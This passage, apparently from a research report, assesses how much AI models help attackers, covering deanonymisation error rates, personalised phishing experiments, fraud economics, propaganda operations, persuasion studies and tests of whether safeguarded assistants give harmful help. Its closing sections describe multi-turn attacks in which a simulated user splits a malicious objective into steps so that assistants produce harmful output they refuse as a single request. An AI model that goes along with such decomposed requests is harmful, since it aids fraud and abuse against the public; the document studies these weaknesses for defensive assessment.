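All the Hacker News users in the agent test had a known identity for the agent to find. An attacker's list of real accounts will include many whose owners have left too few traces to be identified. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in practice, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary users than about those in the test.

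Even if they are right about this, precision can fall sharply. Suppose an attacker runs the agent on 1,000 accounts and only 100 of the owners can be identified. The agent finds 67 per cent of those, or about 67 people. If it also names the wrong person for 25 in every 338 accounts, as in the test, it makes about 74 wrong identifications. Only about 67 of the attacker's 141 names are then correct, so precision has dropped from 90 to about 48 per cent, although the agent is no worse than before. The same base-rate problem occurs in medical screening, where a good test for a rare disease can produce more false alarms than true cases.

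Precision could be even lower. In the test, the agent failed to find the right person for 112 users, and it named the wrong person for 25 of them, or 22 per cent. People who can't be identified may resemble those 112 more than the whole group. If the agent named the wrong person for 22 per cent of the 900 unidentifiable owners, there would be roughly 208 wrong names in total and precision would be about 24 per cent. However, the agent might give up more often when a description has very few clues.

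An attacker can reduce the number of wrong matches by requiring stronger evidence. In the LinkedIn test at 99 per cent precision, the system made about 4 or 5 wrong matches in 987 attempts. If the same rates held for 1,000 people of whom 100 have a match, the attacker would get about 45 right names and 5 wrong ones, but would miss more than half of the identifiable people. The researchers measured the web-searching agent at only one level of confidence, so its results don't show this trade-off.

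Errors also raise the cost of each useful result. At 1 to 4 dollars an attempt, searching for 1,000 people costs 1,000 to 4,000 dollars, or about 15 to 60 dollars for each of the 67 correct names. The attacker still doesn't know which of the 141 names are correct, so someone has to check them all, which may take up the investigator's time that the agent was supposed to save.

#### The people whom the agent gets wrong

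Attackers don't always check whether they have identified the right person. A fraudster who has the wrong name wastes one message and does little harm to the person who receives it. But a stalker who has the wrong address frightens a stranger, and an online mob that has the wrong name can get an innocent person fired. A government that wants to unmask 1,000 critics may accept 74 mistaken identifications, particularly if it also wants to intimidate everyone else.

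These false matches are hard to disprove. The agent picks a candidate who fits the clues, so the wrong person will often have the right profession, city and hobby, and anyone who checks the match against the same clues will find that it fits. The wrongly identified person is also linked to everything the real writer said, perhaps about an illness or a crime, and may have no way to prove that the account belongs to someone else. This is an extreme case of the lost context Solove describes, since the facts in the file are about another person.

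Precision and recall describe how useful the system is to the attacker, and neither directly counts the people who are wrongly identified. An assessor should therefore also report the number of wrong identifications per 1,000 people searched, and the share of those people who could have been identified at all. An agent that produces 67 right names and 74 wrong ones scores lower on the usual measure of uplift than one that produces 67 right names and none wrong, but it may be more dangerous to the public.

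### Whether a profile makes an attack work better

Most experiments on how useful profiles are involve spear phishing. Some researchers send messages and count how many recipients click a link, while others ask people to rate how convincing or suspicious the messages are. Ratings can help explain why a message works, but people who know they are judging messages read them more carefully than people clearing a full inbox.

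The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported an early and widely cited result. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues later published the experiment in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). Their system collected public information about each participant, produced an accurate profile in 88 per cent of cases, and wrote an email based on the information. The experiment divided 101 participants into four groups. In the group that received fully automated emails, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as in the group that received emails by human experts. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked.

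The profile should not be credited with the whole rise from 12 to 54 per cent. The control emails were arbitrary scam messages, so the automated ones were probably better written as well as more personal. The tie with human experts is also weak evidence that the two perform equally well. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, and the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent.

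#### A large field experiment

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Personalised emails written by models had a click rate of 10.0 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for generic emails. Personalising an email cost about 3 cents.

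The researchers describe this as almost tripling the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from one of the institutes involved, gives the figure as 2.4 times, which matches the comparison with the human-written generic email alone. Both figures compare different kinds of people, because only employees with public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing. If people with public information online click more often on any email, part of the apparent gain comes from that difference and not from the personalisation.

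The study also allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers sent generic emails to some employees who did have public information. Of the 547 generic emails delivered to this group, 32 (5.9 per cent) led to a click, compared with 330 of the 3,177 personalised emails delivered (10.4 per cent). (The published figure of 10.0 per cent includes emails that never arrived.) The click rate for personalised emails was thus about 1.8 times the rate for generic ones, well below a tripling, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.5.

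Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the profile. The generic emails were a request to reset a password and an invitation to a survey, while most of the personalised ones were about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. An academic might be more likely to click on a conference invitation than on a password reset, even if the invitation contained nothing personal.

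More information about the target didn't make personalised emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of these emails into three groups by profile length. The click rates were 12.7 per cent for the shortest profiles, 12.1 for the middle group and 6.3 for the longest. People with the longest profiles clicked on generic emails at a rate of about 5.5 per cent, so personalisation made almost no difference for them. People with short profiles clicked on generic emails about as often, which suggests that well-documented people aren't simply warier. The researchers found that the models strayed from the known facts when given more of them, which made the emails vaguer.

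A senior researcher did much better than the models with the same material, spending five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each. Of the 99 who received an email, 24 clicked. This suggests that the profiles contained more useful information than the models used. The researchers consider their click rates a lower bound because they used small models, which they ran on their own hardware for privacy, and had told employees in advance to expect phishing. Stronger models would probably do better. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the automated emails did as well as the experts' emails, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement would come from better use of the profile.

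#### What people say about personalised messages

Two further studies in 2026 relied on ratings. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) reported on emails that models had written from people's public Instagram posts. Seventy volunteers rated how suspicious emails were on a scale from 1 to 5. The model-written emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44.

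The volunteers weren't the people described in the emails, so they couldn't tell whether a personal detail was true. Typically, only one or two details from a person's posts reached the email, and the model made up most of the other names and places. An email that seemed specific to a volunteer might therefore have mentioned several things that the intended victim knew had never happened. The user study also had no model-written emails without personal details. Its volunteers found the model's emails slightly less suspicious than ordinary business emails (2.75 against 3.11), which suggests that they were responding partly to the polished writing.

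*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of personal detail. In the September study, 180 American workers each judged up to eight emails about their own job, all written by GPT-4o. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most detailed also used the person's name, job title and responsibilities, a colleague's name and a shared project. Between these two levels, the average rating for convincingness rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9 to 43.0 per cent. At the two levels in between, the increase in the share who said they would click was too small to distinguish from chance.

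The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and nobody clicked on anything. The model worked from the participants' own descriptions of their jobs, which gave it more accurate information than an attacker would usually have. Even so, a third of the comments about personal relevance were negative, often because a message didn't fit the person's work. One participant who didn't write lesson plans objected to an email about them.

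Among the people who wouldn't have opened the link, fewer said they would report the most personal emails as phishing (28 per cent, down from 37) and more said they would delete them. If people behave this way at work, a personalised campaign might last longer before security staff hear about it, an advantage that counting only clicks would not measure.

| Study | What people did | Comparison | Result | What else differed |
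|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicked | Personalised by a model vs arbitrary scam emails | 54% vs 12% | Quality of writing, scenario |
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicked | Personalised by models vs generic, people with public information only | 10.4% vs 5.9% | Topic and sender |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Rated suspicion from 1 to 5 | Personalised by models vs real phishing | 2.75 vs 4.44 | Quality of writing, scenario |
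| Francia and colleagues | Said what they would do | Most vs least personal detail, same model | 43.0% vs 31.9% said they would click | Scenario and tone varied from email to email |

The gain from personalisation shrinks as the comparison gets fairer. Personalisation appears to multiply success by more than four in the first row, about 1.8 in the second and about 1.35 in the last. An assessor shouldn't average these figures, because they measure different outcomes in different groups. But they are good reason to distrust any large figure from a study whose control messages were simply worse.

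#### What a wrong profile costs the attacker

Francia and colleagues' participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong, so the value of a profile must depend on its accuracy. Let q be the share of profiles that are right, R the click rate when the profile is right and W the rate when it is wrong. The overall click rate is then:

qR + (1 − q)W

None of these experiments measured W, but assumed values show how it matters. If 12 per cent of people click when the profile is right, 3 per cent when it is wrong and 6 per cent on a generic email, more than a third of the profiles must be right for personalising to raise the click rate. With the 88 per cent accuracy that Heiding and colleagues reported, the click rate would be about 11 per cent. It would be about 7 per cent for an attacker who begins with pseudonymous accounts and gets only 48 per cent of the names right. If only 24 per cent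 were right, it would be about 5 per cent, which is lower than for the generic email.

Researchers could measure all three rates with consenting volunteers. The same model would write every message on the same topic, and researchers would randomly give it the recipient's own profile, another person's profile or no profile. The difference between the first and third conditions would measure the value of a correct profile. The second condition would show the damage from a wrong one.

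### Political persuasion and other uses of a profile

The best evidence from outside phishing suggests that tailoring has a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Giving the models information about the person increased the shift by less than one percentage point on average. Other changes had much larger effects. The models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive with additional training for persuasion, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive with instructions about how to argue. The most persuasive models gave answers with many factual claims, which work on many people without tailoring.

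The information about each person came from survey answers, which contain much less detail than years of posts. A richer profile might have had more effect, although Czybik and colleagues' result for long profiles gives reason to doubt it. Personal details also serve different purposes in the two tasks. Naming a real project makes it more believable that a fraudulent email comes from a colleague, but knowing someone's occupation doesn't improve the case for a tax. An assessor therefore shouldn't use the political result to dismiss the risk of fraud, or the phishing results to predict how well tailored propaganda would work.

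Neither kind of experiment covers everything an attacker can do with a profile. In the cases Anthropic published, the operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria used profiles to decide whom to approach, and the extortionist used stolen financial records to decide how much to demand. The woman with the retired man's posts might use her profile of him to pick a week when his daughter is travelling and can't answer the phone. The phishing researchers sent messages to everyone in their sample and measured only whether the wording worked, so their results don't include any gain from choosing the right victim, moment or price.

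Choosing targets better could help an attacker more than improving the wording of his message. Suppose he has time to pursue only 50 of 1,000 people, and 5 per cent of the 1,000 would fall for his fraud. If he chose at random, he would expect to find two or three victims. If a model's profiles let him choose 50 people of whom 20 per cent are vulnerable, he would find ten with the same message. Researchers could test this without deceiving anyone. They could ask a model and an investigator to rank consenting volunteers by how likely they are to fail a harmless test of judgement, then compare both rankings with the results.

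## Measuring help with multiplying an attack

A novice trial would put the uplift ratio of the swindler with one working message at about 1, even if the assistant let him write to 300 people in five languages instead of 20 in one, because he already knows how to defraud people. Counting his usable attempts would show the gain, but an assessor also needs to know how much time and money each attempt takes, because that determines which people are worth defrauding.

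### When a target is worth attacking

A financially motivated attacker profits from a target, on average, only if the success rate multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. For example, a fraud that works on 1 per cent of people and brings in $2,000 when it works yields an average of $20 per person. If finding, researching and writing to each person costs the swindler $50 in labour, he loses an average of $30 per attempt and has little reason to target these people. If an assistant cuts the cost to $2, he makes an average of $18 per attempt, even though neither his skill nor his victims' susceptibility has changed.

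By the same rule, the smallest gain worth pursuing is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. He needs victims who can lose more than $5,000 if each attempt costs $50, but only more than $200 if it costs $2. A lower cost can also make up for a lower success rate. If the assistant's messages worked only half as well as his own, he would still make $8 per attempt. A test that compared the messages one by one would miss this extra harm, because it would show only that the assistant's messages were worse.

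Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research states the rule in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* as:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including the failures, and C is the full cost, including finding victims and turning access into money. An assessor who enters only the price of the assistant's text as C will conclude that everyone is worth attacking. Herley points out that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and there would be much more spam than there is.

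A lower cost per attempt also lets the attacker choose targets less carefully. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for the fraud. If each attempt costs $50 and each success gains $2,000, the attacker needs one success in 40 attempts to break even. He must then find a visible sign that, by Herley's formula, is about 250 times as common among people who would fall for the fraud as among everyone else. If each attempt costs $2, he needs only one success in 1,000, and a sign that is ten times as common is enough.

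### Broad attacks and tailored ones

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks into two types. Scalable attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach, while targeted attacks take effort for each person. Threatpost's news report on the paper, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example of phishing, where ten million emails cost hardly more than five million once the attacker has the infrastructure. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so she has to pick those worth much more than average and be able to see who they are. Because wealth and fame are concentrated in a few people, she ignores nearly everyone else. Herley offered this as a reason so many people neglect security and come to no harm.

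*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. This argument was good when a person had to do the searching, but it is weaker now that a model can read public posts. In the German university experiment, personalising a phishing email cost about 3 cents.

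Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that models free attackers from having to choose between broad and tailored attacks. They imagine a criminal group that already runs ransomware or phishing campaigns but is short of time and money, which is almost a textbook case of operational scaling. The group treats all its victims alike because it lacks the resources to read each one's files. A model could read them and find what each victim would pay most to recover or keep private.

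They tested part of this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Language models found over 600 passwords with a precision above 95 per cent. Conventional software for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 with a precision just below 70 per cent. Running the models on the whole archive cost roughly $60 to $100, at least 40 times the software's $1.50. That was still far cheaper than paying a person, who would need almost 1,400 hours at ten seconds per email.

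The models also found material suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair, which Carlini and colleagues used to argue that attackers could tailor their demands. The experiment didn't test whether an attacker could turn such a secret into money. The researchers acknowledged in 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected falling prices to change this. They also thought that current models would add little for states, because states already have all the resources they need. A few months later, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work for a state-sponsored group, which suggests that the researchers underestimated how much states value saved labour.

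Their argument that unreliability hardly matters to criminals holds only if a failed attempt has no further consequences. In that case, an attacker who fails a tenth of the time loses only a tenth of the value. But a clumsy attempt can alert the victim's bank or employer, who may then block attempts that would have worked.

### What to measure

An assessor can describe this kind of help with five measures. Each compares an operator who uses the model with the same operator using templates, translation software or hired labour.

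| Measure | How to obtain it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | Divide all spending, including labour, by the number of people reached | Counting only the price of the model |
| Output per operator | Count usable attempts per hour of the operator's time | Counting drafts that nobody could use |
| Quality as volume grows | Compare response rates, or blind ratings of random samples, at low and high volume | Judging only the best examples |
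| Languages and channels | Count those in which a native speaker or regular user accepts the result | Counting every language the model can produce |
| Human minutes left per case | Time everything a person still does for each target, up to collecting the money | Timing only the step that the model does |

The last measure limits how much the others can improve. Suppose the swindler spends 30 minutes on each target: 5 on finding the person, 10 on writing, and 15 on answering questions and arranging payment. An assistant that writes instantly saves him 10 minutes, so he can handle only 1.5 times as many people as he could alone. If it also takes over the conversation and enough of the remaining work to leave him 3 minutes per target, he can handle ten times as many as he could alone. An assessor who timed only the writing would record an enormous gain in both cases.

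*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) works out the same limit for propaganda. A worker either writes posts by hand or checks a model's drafts and publishes the usable ones. If checking a draft is α times as fast as writing a post, and a share p of the drafts are usable, the worker's output is multiplied by roughly α × p. A worker who checks drafts four times as fast as he writes posts, and can use half of them, publishes twice as much. Apart from a small computing cost, the model saves money whenever α × p is greater than 1.

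Musser estimated from reported wages and workloads in Russian operations that a hand-written post costs 44 cents on average. Computing adds about a cent per draft. An operator who publishes every draft unchecked therefore cuts the cost of a post by a factor of about 44, compared with a factor of 2 for the worker in the example. At these prices, whether the model's output is good enough to publish unread matters much more than how cheap the model is.

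Researchers could measure all this safely with a harmless message that already works, such as an invitation to a free museum day. Volunteers would adapt it for several hundred consenting recipients in different languages. Some volunteers would use an assistant, and others would use templates and translation software. The researchers would record how long the volunteers took and compare the response rates for the first 50 recipients and the last 50. They would put the recipients in random order so that an easy batch at the start would not distort the result.

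### Influence operations before and after models

Influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, provide more evidence about volume than fraud does because their output is public. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts to forecast that cheap text would attract more propagandists, favour firms that sell propaganda as a service, increase the size of campaigns and make one-to-one conversations with the public possible. They also listed what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that believes it. Being able to write more text doesn't provide the last two.

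The prediction about hired firms has some support. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the head of investigations at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services. This is one investigator's impression rather than a count of firms.

Musser made a more precise forecast by running his cost model with 10,000 sets of plausible values. He found that, on average, a language model starts to save money when a quarter of its drafts are usable. At three quarters, it would cut the cost of writing by about two thirds, or around $3 million over 10 million posts, which is a small sum for a government. Twitter's disclosures suggest that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted some 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, so the cost of writing had evidently not stopped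 them. Musser also notes that maintaining fake accounts is often more expensive than producing the content.

#### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation before and after it adopted a model. The operation, DC Weekly, looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence network. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a political slant, which became clear when the site accidentally published some of the model's notes. The researchers had a nearly complete record of what the site published, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

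After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and the researchers made the comparison fairer by using the busier period before that as their baseline. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site therefore published more without an obvious loss of quality, which matches the forecasts.

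It is harder to say how much of the increase came from the model, because other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge. The old method of copying and pasting was already quick, and rewriting adds a step. If the model raised output, it probably did so elsewhere, for example by choosing the articles. The leaked notes show that it scored possible sources for importance. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on it, so 2.4 is a ratio of total output, not output per operator.

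The researchers also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch. Their main measure, which is how many topics an average article mixes together, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That is an increase of about 55 per cent, although they call it almost double, and a site could score higher without covering anything new. Their other evidence is more convincing. Before the switch, the site depended on a few fiercely partisan outlets that already had the slant it wanted. Afterwards, it could take an ordinary news story, or one from Russian state media, and have the model add the slant.

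Most of these articles served to make the site look genuine, so that it could plant more than a dozen carefully invented stories, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated that claim. Dividing the site's influence by its number of articles would give a meaningless average, because a handful of stories caused most of the damage.

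#### Choosing a unit of output

Output per operator depends heavily on what counts as output and who counts as an operator. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency that published almost 1,000 pieces a week around the 2016 US election, or about 2.5 per person. Musser cites a Russian news report that an apparently related group expected each worker to write 200 comments per shift, or 1,000 in a five-day week. The second figure is about 400 times the first, though neither group used a language model. The first figure averages memes, blogs and fake personas over the whole team, while the second covers only short comments and the people who write them. If a study counted one way for its baseline and the other way for its assisted figure, the difference in counting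 could greatly inflate or hide the model's uplift.

An attacker who uses AI to produce more material doesn't necessarily produce good material. In November 2025, the analytics company Graphika reported on nine influence operations, some of them state-linked, that had adopted AI for text, translation, images and video. They often used it badly, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

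### Quality across thousands of conversations

Herley pointed out that "Nigerian prince" fraud starts as a mass mailing and then turns into slow, individual manipulation. A swindler can copy the first message in seconds, but if 50 people reply, he has to deal with each of them himself. Whether a model can take over these conversations depends on how well it holds a conversation without supervision.

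The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

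The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. This reduced the gap to 4.1 points. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the models' average.

Speed explains most of the lead. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the two were equally persuasive. This tie matters more than the lead for assessing scaling, because a fraudster who wanted to hide that he was using a model would probably slow it down. The slowed model could still match a coached champion in every conversation it held at once, while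 a debater can hold only one at a time.

The models also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. An operator who doesn't care about the truth can therefore skip fact-checking, which further reduces the minutes of human work per case.

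In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, far more than it raised. A real appeal wouldn't cap donations at £1, but the break-even rule still applies to the model, which makes a profit even on these small sums if a conversation costs less than 21 pence.

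These results don't transfer directly to fraud. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and typically talked for 10 to 14 minutes, while most people delete a stranger's message. Giving pennies from a bonus to a famous charity is also much easier than sending savings to someone you have never met. The figures are also averages, which can hide conversations that went badly wrong. Offending one person in 100 would barely change the average, but if that person reports the account, the operator could lose contact with the other 99.

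The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations in the fourth experiment. This seriously limits a propagandist who wants to change opinions lastingly, and he may have to repeat the conversation. It limits fraud much less, because a swindler needs to persuade the victim only until the payment goes through.

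### Official fraud figures

If assistants greatly multiply fraud, the losses should eventually appear in crime statistics. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first counted AI separately in its report for 2025. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), IC3 received 22,364 complaints linked to AI, with losses of about $893 million. Total reported losses were $20.877 billion. According to PPC Land, IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in total, and losses rose 26 per cent from the previous year. Complaints linked to AI accounted for about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

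The average loss in a complaint linked to AI was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take, because investment fraud, where people lose large sums with or without AI, makes up a larger share of the AI losses. It accounted for $632 million of them, or 71 per cent, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In IC3's overall figures, it accounts for $8.6 billion, or about 41 per cent of losses.

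The count of AI cases depends largely on what victims noticed. They may later realise that a voice was cloned, but they have no way of knowing that a model wrote a well-written message. Victims are therefore least likely to report the kind of help that matters most for scaling. The FBI says that the AI figures may be too low, and SecureWorld calls the $893 million a minimum.

That is a fair description of how much fraud involved AI, but it doesn't show how much fraud AI caused. Some victims would have lost the same money to the same swindler without AI. A complaint could also mention AI because the swindler advertised an AI trading system, even if he didn't use a model to find or persuade anyone. The 26 per cent rise in total losses doesn't show how much fraud AI caused either, because it also reflects changes in reporting, payment methods and the number of people committing fraud.

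Researchers might learn more by comparing fraud losses across languages. Models learned to write some languages well years before others. If models multiply fraud, losses should rise first among speakers of the languages they learned early, especially where foreign fraudsters had struggled to write convincingly. Police forces would have to record the language of the messages and whether the writing was fluent, since victims can judge fluency much better than they can judge whether AI was involved.

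### What more volume can't remove

Email filters, phone companies and social networks block many senders before their messages can deceive anyone, partly by checking for sudden increases in volume. Herley observes that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide, so defenders notice it and imitators start competing for the same victims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive model may not be able to reach its intended audience, and they expect platforms to tighten their checks on who is writing.

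Even a successful deception may not produce any money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who take over bank accounts need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. Herley writes that a mule is useful only once or twice, which makes recruiting mules the main limit on the business of stealing bank passwords. If an assistant raises the number of successful deceptions from 10 to 100 a month but the thief's mules can move only 20 payments a month, the thief's income doubles instead of growing tenfold. Cryptocurrency reduces the need for mules because its payments are hard to reverse, but the authorities can still step in while a fraud is under way. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that an FBI programme has warned more than 8,000 people during ongoing cryptocurrency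 investment frauds and reduced losses by over $500 million.

People's attention is also limited, so someone who receives ten times as many fraudulent messages won't read ten times as many, and may become more suspicious of all of them. In the earlier example, if the success rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the expected take falls to $2, so an attempt that costs $2 only breaks even. Competition could push many frauds towards breaking even, because cheap assistants are available to every swindler. This would hurt the swindlers more than it would protect the public, since 20,000 attempts at a 0.1 per cent success rate produce 20 victims, while 1,000 attempts at 1 per cent produce 10.

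Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators often discovered influence operations because many accounts posted the same text. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that repetition also helped the propagandists, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. A language model can repeat the claim in different words each time, which makes these campaigns harder to detect this way. In an interview with the Georgetown McCourt School of Public Policy, Goldstein and his colleague Renée DiResta say that older fake accounts also misused slang and copied material, while newer models can write convincingly for a particular community.

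Once DC Weekly began using a language model, searching for its sentences no longer led to the original articles. But Wack and colleagues could still match many of its stories to their sources, because both versions appeared on the same day with the same pictures, facts and quotations. Rewording a message doesn't change the bank account it leads to, the accounts that send it or the hours when those accounts are active. Defenders who rely on matching text will therefore lose more of their ability to detect an attack than those who look for shared accounts and payments.

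The company that runs the model can also see the pattern, because it sees all the requests together even if every recipient sees a different message. Musser estimated that each time a provider closes a propagandist's account, regaining access costs about $7 of a worker's time. If the provider caught one draft in ten, that would add about 68 cents to the cost of each draft, and writing by hand for 44 cents would be cheaper. But if the propagandist could download a model that works 90 per cent as well, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, or under 3 cents each.

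## Testing whether the assistant actually gives the help

Most of the experiments described so far measure what people can do with a model that gives the help they request. A swindler with an ordinary subscription may not get that help, because the developer may have trained the assistant to refuse, given it standing instructions not to help, or added filters that block certain answers. An assessor therefore needs to test the model without safeguards, to see how much it could add to a user's abilities if they failed, and with safeguards, to see what an ordinary customer gets.

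### What a model could add and what an assistant does add

The difference is easy to see when a company releases one model in two versions. Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only the Fable version has the extra safeguards and is on general release. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

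With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks on known flaws in an outdated version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic reports no such result for Fable 5.1. Its filters triggered consistently in hacking tests, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that it gives users no more help with hacking than the older model.

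The baseline for that conclusion is another AI model, Opus 4.8, which can itself help a hacker. ExploitBench, a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a working attack. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* gives Anthropic's average scores for the previous generation as 10.75 flags for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8. A customer whose requests all went to Opus 4.8 would be using a model with about half of Mythos 5's score, but might still get much further than with a web search.

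Standing instructions also affect how often the model helps with harmful requests. Anthropic sent the new model such requests in seven languages, with the production filters off. Graders marked 5.3 per cent of the replies as harmful when the model was used through the programming interface with no instructions from the company, and about 0.5 per cent when it had the instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chat product. The graders were deliberately strict, and many of the replies they marked as harmful had discouraged the user but still gave too much procedural detail.

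Refusal tests and uplift trials measure different parts of the same quantity. Let p₀ be a beginner's chance of success alone, p₁ his chance with an assistant that cooperates, and c the share of conversations in which it does cooperate. If a refusal leaves him where he started, the assistant raises his chance of success by:

c × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a weak assistant cooperates 86 per cent of the time and, when it does, raises a beginner's chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent. On average, it adds about 1.7 percentage points. A strong assistant that cooperates only 14 per cent of the time but raises the chance from 10 to 40 per cent adds an average of 4.2 points. The strong assistant helps the beginner more than twice as much, although it would look far safer on a test that counted only refusals.

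### HarmAmp's conversation test

HarmAmp estimates c for whole conversations. Guo and colleagues reserved 132 of the malicious scenarios for their final test. A language model, Qwen3-14B, plays the user. It follows the scenario's plan, which has about four steps, and bases each message on the assistant's earlier replies. WildGuard, a content moderation model, then judges whether the assistant's replies are harmful. The harm score is the share of conversations in which the assistant produces a harmful completion. For comparison, the researchers also gave each assistant the whole objective in a single request.

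| Assistant | Harm score for one request | Harm score for a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% (13 of 132) | 86.36% (114 of 132) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% (1 of 132) | 42.42% (56 of 132) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% (0 of 132) | 14.39% (19 of 132) |

Qwen3-4B helped with more than two fifths of these scenarios in conversation, but a developer who tested only single requests would have concluded that it almost never helps with them.

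Part of the increase could come from the number of replies, because an assistant that replies four times has four chances to produce something harmful. But if each of Llama's replies had the same 9.85 per cent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, its score over a typical conversation would be only about 35 per cent. On the same assumption, Qwen3-4B would reach about 3 per cent and GPT-5-mini would stay at zero. The measured scores are much higher, so the assistants probably respond differently when they receive the objective one step at a time.

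The extra test used AgentHarm scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the plans. Llama scored 73 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored 38 per cent. These results make it less likely that the high scores on the main benchmark are a quirk of the plans Claude wrote for it.

### What the harm score leaves out

The harm score counts harmful completions, not how much they add to a user's abilities. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score, but it is a small model from 2024 and its advice may often be poor.

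A conversation also gets the same score whether the assistant helps with one step and then refuses or completes the whole plan. HarmAmp's plans already specify the product the user wants, so researchers could write harmless equivalents and check whether the assistant delivers a working product. This would distinguish assistants that merely say something objectionable from those that are useful to a criminal.

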